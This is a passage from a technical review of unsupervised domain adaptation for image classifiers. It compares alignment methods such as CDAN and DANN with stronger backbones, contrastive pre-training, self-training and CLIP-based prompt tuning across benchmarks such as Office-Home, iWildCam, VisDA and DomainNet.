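| AFN | 85.5 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 46.7 |
| MDD | 86.4 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 42.8 |
| MCC | 88.9 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 45.6 |

Alignment was still useful. CDAN beat source-only training on all four datasets, by 6.0 points on Office-Home, 11.8 on CUB, 1.0 on iWildCam and 5.9 on DomainNet. The baseline was reasonable, since it used the same backbone, colour augmentation and a learning rate tuned on source data. However, each of the other four methods did worse than source-only training on one dataset, and the scores have no error bars.

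The methods ranked differently than they had in papers that used ResNets. On Office-Home, MDD led CDAN by 2.0 points in the published ResNet-50 scores but trailed it by 3.1 points on ConvNeXt-XL. Kim's group warned that methods may be overfitted to the backbone researchers used to develop them.

Another possibility is that settings chosen for ResNet don't suit the new backbones. The team tested this by varying CDAN's penalty weight and MCC's temperature, with Office-Home clipart as the target. The best values were the same for small and large networks. Across settings, accuracy also varied less on Swin-L (a standard deviation of 4.2 points) than on Swin-S (8.3 points). But CDAN and MCC were the two best methods on Office-Home, and the team did not run this test on MDD or AFN, which did worse.

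### A swap in the Office-Home results

The paper claims that every adaptation method hurt accuracy when the Office-Home target was clipart, but this claim seems to come from two swapped numbers. It would also be a surprising result, since DANN had helped most on that target in Musgrave and colleagues' tests.

The source-only scores on art and clipart for ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L are swapped between two of the paper's tables. ConvNeXt-XL, for example, scores 85.1% on art and 74.0% on clipart in the earlier table of source-only models, but 74.0% on art and 85.1% on clipart in the table of adaptation results. The official supplement by Kim and colleagues matches the earlier table, and every other backbone in the supplement also scores lower on clipart than on art when trained on photographs.

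Correcting the swapped scores removes the negative transfer. All five methods improve accuracy on clipart with both backbones, by 3.3 to 10.6 points, and on art, by 0.9 to 6.7 points. For example, CDAN's 84.6% on clipart with ConvNeXt-XL becomes a gain of 10.6 points instead of a loss of 0.5. The Office-Home averages don't change, because swapping the scores doesn't change their sum.

### DANN on camera traps

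Negative transfer on iWildCam remained large after the backbone was replaced. DANN lowered accuracy by 15.3 points with ConvNeXt-XL and by 13.0 points with Swin-L. Because accuracy fell with both backbones, a single failed run is unlikely to explain the result.

In the WILDS experiments, DANN had roughly tied with ERM on this dataset. Those experiments used macro F1, whereas Kim and colleagues report plain accuracy, which gives common species more weight. Sagawa's team aligned the source with unlabelled photographs from 3,215 other cameras, while Kim's team used about 14,000 from 32 cameras and tested on 48 others.

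A few busy cameras may supply much of the data in a pool of 32, so its species frequencies can easily differ from those in the source. Matching the features would then push the model towards the wrong proportion of each species, and the correction would not suit the 48 test cameras either. Label shift is therefore a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain why CDAN gained a point from the same images. CDAN's features may have matched less closely, or giving its domain classifier the predicted species may have kept training from reaching the worst solutions.

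Replacing the backbone improved accuracy much more than adaptation did here. Source-only accuracy was 70.7% with ResNet-50 and 81.5% with ConvNeXt-XL, a gain of 10.8 points, while the best adaptation method added 1.0 point. The ResNet-50 figure is probably slightly inflated, because that model's learning rate was chosen using target labels.

### Do the gains shrink?

Kim's group ran adaptation methods on a ResNet only to check the settings, using CDAN and MCC on one Office-Home pair. The group's results therefore provide little evidence about whether a better backbone makes alignment less useful. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) tested this directly by running each method on several backbones in one codebase.

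The comparison needed a common codebase because the existing ones gave different baselines. With every adaptation loss switched off and training on the source alone, the original code for several methods gave substantially different target accuracies. These should have matched, since none of the adaptation methods was in use. The MDD code used a deeper classifier, MCC's added batch normalisation, CDAN's averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, and AdaMatch's used stronger augmentation on the source. A paper that compares scores from two of these codebases is therefore partly measuring differences in implementation.

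Kalluri and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with four newer networks of about the same size, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so the differences come from architecture, not extra data. Trained on DomainNet photographs and tested on clipart without adaptation, ResNet-50 reached 44.85% accuracy and a small Swin reached 55.51%. The Swin result was a point higher than the best published ResNet-50 result with adaptation that they cite, 54.5%.

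Adaptation still helped on the newer networks, but usually by less. In adapting from photographs to clipart, the best method improved on source-only accuracy by 20% with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT (another transformer) and 7% with Swin. These percentages are relative to source-only accuracy, so the same gain in points is a smaller percentage when that accuracy is higher. A gain of 5 points is a 10% improvement on an accuracy of 50%, but only 6.25% on an accuracy of 80%.

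Even when converted to points, the gains are not fully comparable, because a better baseline leaves fewer errors to fix. The last column of this table therefore divides the gain in points by the baseline's error rate.

| Source → target | Backbone | Source-only accuracy | Best relative gain | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs → clipart (DomainNet) | ResNet-50 | 44.85 | 20% | 9.0 | 16% |
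| Photographs → clipart (DomainNet) | DeiT | 50.75 | 10% | 5.1 | 10% |
| Photographs → clipart (DomainNet) | Swin | 55.51 | 7% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Art → product photographs (Office-Home) | ResNet-50 | 53.33 | 18% | 9.6 | 21% |
| Art → product photographs (Office-Home) | Swin | 72.56 | 8% | 5.8 | 21% |

In the shift from photographs to clipart, the gain from adaptation fell by more than Swin's lower error rate can explain. Adaptation removed 16% of ResNet-50's errors. Removing the same share of Swin's errors would have gained about 7.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Swin seems to already avoid many of the errors that adaptation would have fixed. In the shift from art to product photographs, the lower error rate explains the whole fall, because the best method removed about a fifth of the errors with either backbone.

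Kim's experiments with much larger backbones don't suggest a steady decline in the benefit of alignment either. How much alignment adds to a strong backbone depends heavily on the shift. On ConvNeXt-XL, CDAN removed 36% of the remaining errors on Office-Home, 42% on CUB, 11% on DomainNet and 5% on iWildCam.

These gains probably overstate what a user would get. Kalluri and colleagues held out target images for testing, which many earlier papers had not done, but they used the test accuracy to decide when to stop training. Each gain in the table is also the best of several methods. However, they kept the settings from the original papers, most of which used ResNets, so some methods might do better on Swin with new settings. CDAN was the best method with Swin on the photographs-to-clipart task, and its usual penalty weight had also suited the larger networks in Kim's check.

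Some methods designed for transformers also lost their lead when all methods used the same backbone. The original PMTrans paper used a transformer backbone but compared it with older methods on ResNet-50. With DeiT as the shared backbone, CDAN beat PMTrans on DomainNet. A similar caution applies to *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which combines alignment with contrastive learning. Its advantage is clearest on networks trained from scratch, and ViT-B scores higher across its single-source tables for pretrained models.

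### VisDA with a vision transformer

VisDA scores rose a great deal after researchers moved to transformers, but most of the measured increase came from additions to the alignment methods. *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training* (Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues, 2022) reports that changing only the backbone, from ResNet-101 to the mid-sized ViT-B/16, moved CDAN's score from 80.6% to 79.6%.

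Their own method, smooth domain adversarial training (SDAT), changes how the network learns from source labels. Ordinary training computes the gradient at the current weights $\theta$. SDAT first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that most increases the classification loss $L$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

It then computes the gradient of the classification loss at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$ and uses it to update the original weights $\theta$. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\rho=0.05$, the temporary move $\hat\epsilon$ is (0.03, 0.04). This training favours solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. The team found that it made adversarial training more stable.

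SDAT smooths the classification loss but not the domain loss. On one Office-Home pair, smoothing only the classification loss raised accuracy from 54.3% to 55.7%, while smoothing only the domain loss lowered it to 51.0%. The paper's explanation for the drop is that a smoothed domain classifier gives a worse estimate of how far apart the domains are.

*MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) added a form of self-training on top of this. It masks 70% of a target image in square blocks and trains the network to predict the class from the rest. The pseudo-label comes from a self-ensembling teacher that receives the whole image, and the loss is weighted by the teacher's confidence. If the teacher gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6 from the masked image, the loss is $0.9\times(-\ln 0.6)\approx 0.46$.

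The table shows mean accuracy over the 12 VisDA classes, in per cent.

| Training | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| CDAN with smoothing | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| CDAN and MCC | 83.6 | 87.7 |
| CDAN and MCC with smoothing | 84.3 | 89.8 |
| CDAN and MCC with smoothing and masked self-training | 86.9 | 92.8 |

With ViT-B/16, the final score is 13.2 points above CDAN's. MCC, added first, contributes 8.1 points, smoothing then adds 2.1, and masked self-training adds the last 3.0. None of this gain comes from a stronger alignment penalty, because MCC and masked self-training learn from target predictions without matching features, and smoothing changes the classification loss.

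CDAN may still be needed, since all the runs in the table include it and the other parts may work better on features that it has already aligned. Neither paper reports a source-only ViT-B/16 result on VisDA, so we can't tell from the table how much alignment adds to ERM with this backbone. For ResNet-101, Rangwani and colleagues list a source-only score of 52.4%, which suggests a very large gain from CDAN, but they copied that score from earlier work. Copied scores can be far off even for the same method. The copied CDAN score in their table is 73.9%, compared with 80.6% in their own run, and they attribute the difference to batch normalisation in the domain classifier.

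Street scenes allow a more direct comparison of alignment with self-training. Hoyer and colleagues report results for adapting models from video-game images to real streets, scored by how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. On the same ResNet-based network, adversarial alignment scored 44.2 and a self-training method called DACS scored 53.9. A stronger self-training method, DAFormer, scored 56.0 on that network and 68.3 on a transformer.

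Self-training could also hurt performance, though. Adding masked self-training to DAFormer raised its score from 68.3 to 70.6, but adding self-training without the masks lowered it to 50.6.

The pretraining method mattered as well as the architecture. On VisDA, a ViT-B/16 whose pretraining included reconstructing masked images scored 1.4 points lower than one without that step. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) trained several encoders on source data alone, with identical settings, to label every pixel and object in a scene. The encoder pretrained by reconstruction was consistently the weakest, and DINOv2, which learns by matching a teacher network's outputs, was the strongest. The experiment did not test alignment.

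By 2026, methods could reach similar VisDA scores without access to the source images during adaptation. *COSMO* (2026) reports 92.0% using the image-text model CLIP with a ViT-B/16 backbone, 1.1 points above the best method it lists that keeps the source data and has the same backbone. Without source images, a method can't compare source and target features directly, so a high VisDA score no longer requires standard feature alignment. But CLIP's pre-training is very different from ImageNet's, so the 92.0% can't be fairly compared with the 92.8% in the table.

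### How much unlabelled data the methods used

Kalluri and colleagues also tested how much of the unlabelled target data the methods could use. They trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the target images, with three random samples of each size and the same class frequencies in every sample.

With a quarter of the images, the methods nearly always came close to the accuracy they reached with all of them. From photographs to clipart, every method came within 1 point. From paintings to photographs, accuracy levelled off at 10% to 15% of the data. Sampling images at random, without balancing the classes, gave a similar pattern.

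Doubling the source labels from 50% to 100% of the dataset raised accuracy on clipart, the target domain, by about 9% on average, while doubling the number of unlabelled clipart images added less than 0.5%. A developer who already has thousands of target images would therefore probably gain more from labelling extra source images than from collecting more target images, if they can afford the labelling.

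The plateau is compatible with the Ben-David bound, although the team argues that it contradicts the bound because more unlabelled data should reduce target error. The bound only limits how high the error can be, and its sample-size terms shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Once those terms are small, extra target images need not reduce any of the others. The plateau also fits the team's finding that the domain classifier's accuracy stopped changing at about 25% of the data.

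These samples were spread evenly over the target. A random quarter of the photographs from 48 cameras still includes nearly every camera, while taking all the photographs from only 12 of them would leave out the other 36. The results are a good reason not to collect more images from the same sources, but they don't show that a few hospitals or cameras can represent many.

### Scenes in the United States and Asia

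The clearest failure in *UDA-Bench* is on a geographic shift. The GeoPlaces task is to recognise types of place in photographs from Asia (the target) using labelled photographs from the United States (the source). Kalluri and colleagues compared four adaptation methods with source-only training on a ResNet-50, once for each of three pre-training sets of a million labelled images: ImageNet, the scene collection Places-205 and the wildlife collection iNaturalist. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Asian photographs.

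| Pre-training data | Source-only | ToAlign | MemSAC | MDD | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.6 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Places-205 | 42.0 | 34.9 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 36.2 |
| iNaturalist | 31.5 | 26.8 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

All twelve adapted models did worse than the source-only model with the same pre-training. The smallest drop, about 1.5 points, was with MemSAC, which the paper classes as a consistency method. DALN, an adversarial method, dropped by between 5.7 and 7.7 points.

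With ImageNet pre-training, all four methods helped when the shift was in style. They improved on source-only training by 0.9 to 9.3 points when adapting from photographs to clipart on DomainNet, and by 9.6 to 12.7 points when adapting from bird photographs to drawings. Faulty code is therefore an unlikely cause of the losses on GeoPlaces. The stopping rule is also an unlikely cause, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy should have limited the adaptation methods' losses.

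The settings might partly explain the poor result, since the team did not tune them for this dataset. The shift is also less suited to alignment. A drawing of a bird keeps much of the bird's shape and markings, so a network can ignore the style and still recognise the species. A market or a house in Asia may differ from an American one in the features that identify it. Some types of place are also probably more common in one region than the other, and if so, matching the features would force errors. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

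Better pre-training data or a better architecture helped much more. Pre-training on Places-205 instead of ImageNet, with any images that also appear in GeoPlaces removed, raised source-only accuracy by 7.4 points. In a separate comparison using standard ImageNet weights, replacing ResNet-50 with the small Swin raised source-only accuracy from 36.1% to 42.5%.

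## Contrastive pre-training on unlabelled target data

A developer can also pre-train a model contrastively on unlabelled source and target images together, then fine-tune it on the source labels. On the WILDS hospital slides, SwAV pre-training did better than ERM, and DANN did worse. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, tried to explain how features learned this way can transfer even though the domains remain easy to tell apart.

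### Links between images

Contrastive training creates two random augmentations of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It gives the two versions similar features and gives unrelated images dissimilar ones. For a feature extractor $\phi$, the loss that Shen's team analysed is

$$L(\phi)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x'))^2\big]$$

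where $x$ and $x^+$ come from the same original image and $x'$ is unrelated to $x$. The loss falls when the dot product of the matching pair rises and when that of the unrelated pair moves towards zero.

The augmentations are aggressive. A crop may keep only 8% of an image, and changing the colours can remove much of the difference between a photograph and a painting. An augmented clock photo can therefore look like an augmented clock sketch. The theory represents this as a graph in which each image is a node and the weight of an edge is the chance that its two images are augmentations of the same original. There are four kinds of edge:

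- $\rho$ links images of the same class and domain.
- $\alpha$ links images of the same class in different domains.
- $\beta$ links images of different classes in the same domain.
- $\gamma$ links images that differ in both class and domain.

The theory requires $\rho$ to be larger than $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both of those to be larger than $\gamma$. The second condition means that augmentation should be less likely to turn a clock photo into a butterfly sketch than into a clock sketch or a butterfly photo.

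### A four-image example

Suppose the images are a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo, and only the sketches have labels. Suppose also that two augmentations of the same image match in both class and domain with probability $\rho=0.40$. The remaining probabilities are $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.20$ and $\gamma=0.15$, so the condition holds.

If the network has three features, the loss is lowest when they follow the three strongest of the four patterns in this table. A pattern's strength is its eigenvalue in the matrix of probabilities. In the last column, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have swapped values, so the condition fails.

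| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Crossed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

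When the condition holds, the network drops the crossed pattern. The constant feature is the same for every image, so only the class and domain features distinguish the images. Their sizes are the square roots of the strengths, which puts the clock sketch at (0.55, 0.45) and the butterfly sketch at (−0.55, 0.45). The clock photo is at (0.55, −0.45) and the butterfly photo is at (−0.55, −0.45). The sketches differ only in the class feature, so a classifier that separates them by the widest margin uses only that feature and also labels both photos correctly.

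The domain feature still separates sketches from photos perfectly. The divergence in the Ben-David bound is therefore at its maximum of 2, which makes the bound uninformative, yet the target error is zero.

When the condition fails, the network drops the class pattern and keeps the crossed one. The clock sketch and the butterfly photo share a value of 0.55, while the butterfly sketch and the clock photo share −0.55. The classifier still labels both sketches correctly but mislabels both photos.

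The requirement on $\beta$ is stricter than necessary. With $\alpha=0.25$, $\gamma=0.20$ and $\beta=0.15$, the network keeps the class pattern at 0.30 and the crossed pattern at 0.20. The sketch classifier uses both, but the class pattern outweighs the crossed one, so it still classifies the photos correctly. *Beyond Separability* (2022), a follow-up, proves transfer in a more general setting and requires only that $\alpha$ exceed $\gamma$.

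Shen and colleagues extended the example to many classes, with edges drawn at random according to the four probabilities. They proved that target error shrinks as the number of images grows, and shrinks faster the more $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exceed $\gamma$. A simple domain classifier also becomes accurate with more images.

They also constructed a case with two labelled source images and six target images, where augmenting a source image can never produce two of the target images. ERM and DANN can each minimise their loss while mislabelling those two images, which gives a target error of one third. Contrastive pre-training can still label them correctly because it also uses the links between target images. The proof shows that a model can minimise DANN's loss and still mislabel the two images, but not that training would usually produce such a model.

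Contrastive features need not match across domains, so the lower bound on error that label shift imposes on matched features does not apply to them. However, the proof for many classes assumes that classes are equally common in every domain, so it doesn't guarantee good results under label shift.

### Comparison with DANN

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on four benchmarks. The first was a cleaned version of DomainNet with 40 classes and four styles, giving 12 source-target pairs. The second and third, Living-17 and Entity-30, divide ImageNet categories into subtypes, so that a model can, for example, learn "ape" from some species and be tested on others. For the fourth, they trained on STL-10 photographs and used the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs as the target.

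All networks started from random weights. The comparison included DANN and SENTRY, which is a self-training method. In this table, ERM and DANN use the same strong augmentations as contrastive pre-training, while SENTRY uses whichever of its two augmentation settings scored higher. The table shows target accuracy in per cent.

| Data | ERM | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
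| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 |

Alignment with DANN gained 5 to 8 points over ERM on the first three benchmarks. Contrastive pre-training beat ERM on all four and DANN on three. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was 20 points, but DIRT-T, which adds self-training to adversarial alignment, had already reached 75.3% in its own paper.

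On DomainNet, the two methods nearly tied on average, but the results varied widely between pairs. With photographs as the target, contrastive pre-training averaged 59.9% and DANN 46.2%. On the other nine pairs, DANN led by 5.8 points on average and did better on seven. One possible reason is that most of SwAV's settings came from earlier work on ImageNet photographs and may suit sketches and clipart less well.

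Tuning favoured the competing methods, since Shen's team chose their settings by accuracy on the target test set. The team chose SwAV's settings once, without labels, mostly from the pre-training loss on Living-17. But the competing methods in the table ran to the end of training, which hurt SENTRY. When the team stopped training at the best source accuracy, SENTRY reached 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, ahead of contrastive pre-training on both. It is therefore fair to call contrastive pre-training "competitive", but these results don't show that it is generally better.

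The gain depended on the target images. On Living-17, SwAV reached 62.7% accuracy after pre-training on source images alone, slightly less than ERM. It reached 70.4% with target images alone and 75.1% with both. The order was the same on Entity-30, at 52.3%, 60.3% and 62.0%. Adding unlabelled images from related domains raised accuracy by a further 4 to 7 points on the three benchmarks where the team tried it.

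### Separable domains and predicted accuracy

To measure how far apart the domains were, Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen features to distinguish between domains, using augmented images of the same class. On DomainNet, the average error was 7.5% with SwAV's features and 13.6% with DANN's. Substituting these averages into the Ben-David estimate gives divergences of about 1.70 and 1.45. DANN brought the domains closer than SwAV did but was still far from matching them, so near-perfect matching can't explain its gain over ERM either.

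SwAV's features encoded class and domain in almost perpendicular directions, as in the four-image example. The cosine similarity between the weights of class and domain classifiers averaged below 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Class classifiers trained separately on the source and the target had a similarity of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, so the class directions in the two domains were only partly aligned.

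The team estimated $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in a similar way, but with networks trained directly on the images. If a network often confuses augmented clock photos with augmented clock sketches, the two groups are strongly linked. On DomainNet, the average error was 27.4% for $\alpha$, 32.9% for $\beta$ and 25.1% for $\gamma$, so the condition held, though only narrowly for $\alpha$. The team then fitted

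$$\text{target accuracy}\approx\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{w_2}$$

to the 12 DomainNet pairs, measuring accuracy as the improvement over the worst source for the same target. The fit gave $w_1=14.9$ and $w_2=2.7$ and explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's results ($R^2=0.78$). For two other contrastive methods, $R^2$ was 0.79 and 0.60, while for DANN it ranged from 0.23 to 0.51.

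This is encouraging support for the theory, but the sample is small. The estimate of $\alpha/\gamma$ for two styles is the same in both directions, so the 12 pairs give only six different values. The fit is also very sensitive to this ratio, as a 5% rise roughly doubles the predicted value.

A stronger test changed the links directly. On four Living-17 classes, the team pre-trained only on the images that a domain classifier could most confidently assign to one domain, leaving out those that could plausibly belong to either. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size, so images that resemble both domains seem to help transfer.

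A developer can't easily check the condition in advance. Estimating $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ requires knowing the classes of some target images.

### Adding self-training

The theory suggests that a classifier trained on source labels should transfer well from contrastive features. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found that such a classifier often leaves room for improvement. They pre-trained networks with SwAV on source and target images, then used FixMatch to self-train on the same target images. They chose settings using held-out source data.

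They also ran the two methods without any shift. In this setting, known as semi-supervised learning, the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution and only 10% of the labels were available. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns show how many points self-training added to contrastive pre-training.

| Data | ERM | Self-training | Contrastive | Both | Added under shift | Added without shift |
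|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Without shift, self-training added little to contrastive pre-training on VisDA, FMoW and Office-Home. On VisDA, there was little room to improve because contrastive pre-training alone already reached 97.7%. But accuracy was only 43.1% on FMoW and 49.7% on Office-Home, so a lack of room to improve can't be the whole explanation.

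Garg and colleagues explained the difference with a simplified two-class problem. Some input features predict the class in both domains, while others match it perfectly in the source but are random noise in the target. ERM relies heavily on the second kind because they are reliable in the source. With the paper's example values, its formula gives ERM a target accuracy of about 52%, barely better than guessing. Self-training then makes the classifier slightly worse because the pseudo-labels are based on the same misleading features.

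Contrastive pre-training strengthens the useful inputs in the features but keeps some misleading ones, which a classifier trained on source labels still uses. After pre-training, the classifier's pseudo-labels are accurate enough for self-training to remove most of this dependence, which brings target accuracy close to perfect. Without a shift, the labels come from the test distribution, so the classifier has no dependence on source-only patterns for self-training to remove.

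Experiments on the real datasets fit this account. The team froze each network's features and trained new linear classifiers on them, using either source or target labels. Classifiers trained on target labels were about 14 percentage points more accurate with contrastive features than with features trained without contrastive learning. Self-training barely changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on target labels but considerably improved those trained on source labels. Contrastive learning mainly improved the features, and self-training mainly improved how well a source-trained classifier used them.

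The main comparison includes no alignment method, so it doesn't show whether alignment could have provided the same second improvement. All the networks also started from random weights, which matters most on Office-Home. The combined method reached 27.1% there, whereas ERM with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 averaged 62.6% in Musgrave and colleagues' tests, on a different set of source-target pairs. Office-Home has only about 15,600 images, so starting from ordinary pretrained weights would be much better.

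### Limits and later tests

The success of contrastive pre-training depends on whether the augmentations link images of the same class across domains. Changing the colours of tissue slides links images from hospitals with different stains, which may be why SwAV did well on Camelyon17. Random crops of camera-trap photographs may mostly show background, which would link different species at one camera more strongly than the same species at two cameras. SwAV scored below ERM on iWildCam, and Shen and colleagues suggest that their theory could explain this, but they didn't measure the links on that dataset.

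One response is to design augmentations based on known differences between domains. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) keeps generic augmentations for contrastive pre-training on both domains and proposes more targeted ones to improve robustness.

*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, from October 2026, puts alignment back into contrastive pre-training by adding DANN's domain loss. It then freezes the features and trains a classifier on the source labels. With ResNets trained from scratch, the combined method beat DANN on four of six Office-31 pairs, but DANN did far better on the other two and had a higher average, 29.1% against 24.7%.

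With pretrained weights, it scored an average of 3.3 points below plain ViT-B over the single-source pairs on Office-31, 5.9 on Office-Home and 7.1 on DomainNet. But it gained 7.2 points in one test with three Office-Home sources and clipart as the target.

The experiments never removed the domain loss while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show that alignment alone caused these drops in performance. Freezing the features may have contributed. The batches of 8 or 16 images may have too, since contrastive learning compares each image only with the others in its batch. The method's guarantee doesn't rule out such drops, because it assumes that the features relate to the labels in the same way in both domains.

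This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to general-purpose models whose pre-training data didn't include the target domain. Shen's team found that two models pre-trained on ImageNet reached 83.1% and 85.1% on Living-17, well above SwAV's 75.1%. But Living-17 is made from ImageNet, so the models' pre-training data included photographs from the target domain. The training data for a model trained on web photographs may include few pathology slides, or none from the new hospital's scanner, so the model's features might not link that hospital's tumour patches to those from the source hospitals.

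## Alignment on top of CLIP and other image-text models

An image-text model can classify images before a developer trains it on any source labels. CLIP, the most widely used of these models, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned images. Training made each image's features similar to those of its own caption and unlike those of other captions. CLIP can therefore classify images from class names alone, which is called zero-shot classification.

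To sort pictures of vehicles, the developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and encodes it as text. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the prompt for class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how confident the predictions are. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the truck prompt and 0.27 to the bus prompt. With $\tau=0.01$ and only these two classes, the probability of "truck" is about 0.95.

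Zero-shot CLIP is hard to beat on some benchmarks. *Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Vuong, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averages 50.5% accuracy over DomainNet's six styles. M³SDA-β averaged 42.6% on the same benchmark after training on labelled images from five styles and unlabelled images from the sixth. CLIP had far more pre-training data, so the gap doesn't show which algorithm is better, but a developer can download CLIP as easily as an ImageNet network.

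Training on source labels can make CLIP worse on the target. *Distribution-Aware Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compares zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features using ImageNet labels. The classifier was 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet itself but 3.7 to 13.9 points less accurate on four shifted versions of it. On sketches, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 36.0%. Learning the wording of the prompt from the same ImageNet data improved accuracy on all four, so the damage depends on the training method.

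### Four baselines

With an ImageNet backbone, the main question was whether alignment beat strong ERM. With CLIP, a fair test needs four baselines, all with the same image encoder:

- Zero-shot CLIP with good prompts. A method that scores lower than this has made the model worse.
- CLIP trained on source labels only, which measures what those labels add.
- CLIP trained on source labels and then self-trained on target images, with no alignment. This measures what the target images add through pseudo-labels.
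- The full method with only its alignment loss removed, which measures what alignment adds to everything else in the method.

Even the zero-shot baseline varies between papers. For CLIP's ResNet-50 on Office-Home, *CLIP the Divergence* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2024) reports 66.1%, while Vuong's team reports 72.0%. *Combining inherent knowledge of vision-language models with unsupervised domain adaptation* (Westfechtel, Zhang and Harada, 2023) reports between 70.3% and 75.3%, depending on whether it uses one prompt or several and whether it keeps each image's proportions. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by 9.2 points, which is more than most adaptation methods gain over zero-shot CLIP.

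### What the methods align

Many methods described as alignment for CLIP do not match source features with target features. DAPL, from *Domain Adaptation via Prompt Learning* (2022), replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. Some vectors are shared by all domains and others are specific to one, so the prompt for a clipart dog combines shared vectors, clipart vectors and the word "dog". DAPL pseudo-labels the target images with zero-shot CLIP and keeps the labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold. It then trains the vectors on the source labels and these pseudo-labels, which is a form of self-training. Both encoders stay frozen, so the source and target image features can't move closer together.

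PGA has a similar design but treats each domain's loss as a separate objective and tries to align the directions of their gradients rather than the features. For example, if the source gradient for the shared vectors is (1, 2) and the target gradient is (1, −1), their dot product is −1, so a small gradient step on the source loss raises the target loss. Encouraging agreement should steer the shared vectors towards changes that help both domains. PGA also penalises large gradients.

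Vuong and colleagues proposed cluster-preserving prompts because zero-shot pseudo-labels can be poor in unfamiliar domains. Their method trains prompts on the source labels, combines them with CLIP's original prompts to produce better pseudo-labels, and trains a target prompt on those. It also minimises the Wasserstein distance between the target images' features and the classes' text features, which is the least total movement needed to shift one set of points onto the other. Minimising it pulls each class's text features towards the centre of a cluster of target images.

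The cluster term assigns each class an equal share of the target images. This is reasonable for a balanced benchmark but brings back the problem of label shift. When some classes are rarer than others, an exactly equal split mislabels some images, although the cluster term is only one part of the training loss.

CLIP-Div, the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains an ordinary ResNet and uses frozen CLIP only as a guide. Its "absolute divergence" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between CLIP's class probabilities and the ResNet's, averaged over images from both domains. Its "relative divergence" takes the difference in class probabilities between a source image and a target image, and is one minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's difference and the ResNet's. For example, if CLIP's probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the source image and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the target image, its difference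 is (0.6, −0.6, 0). If the ResNet's difference is (0.6, 0, −0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.5 and the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. CLIP-Div also self-trains on pseudo-labels that CLIP helps to choose.

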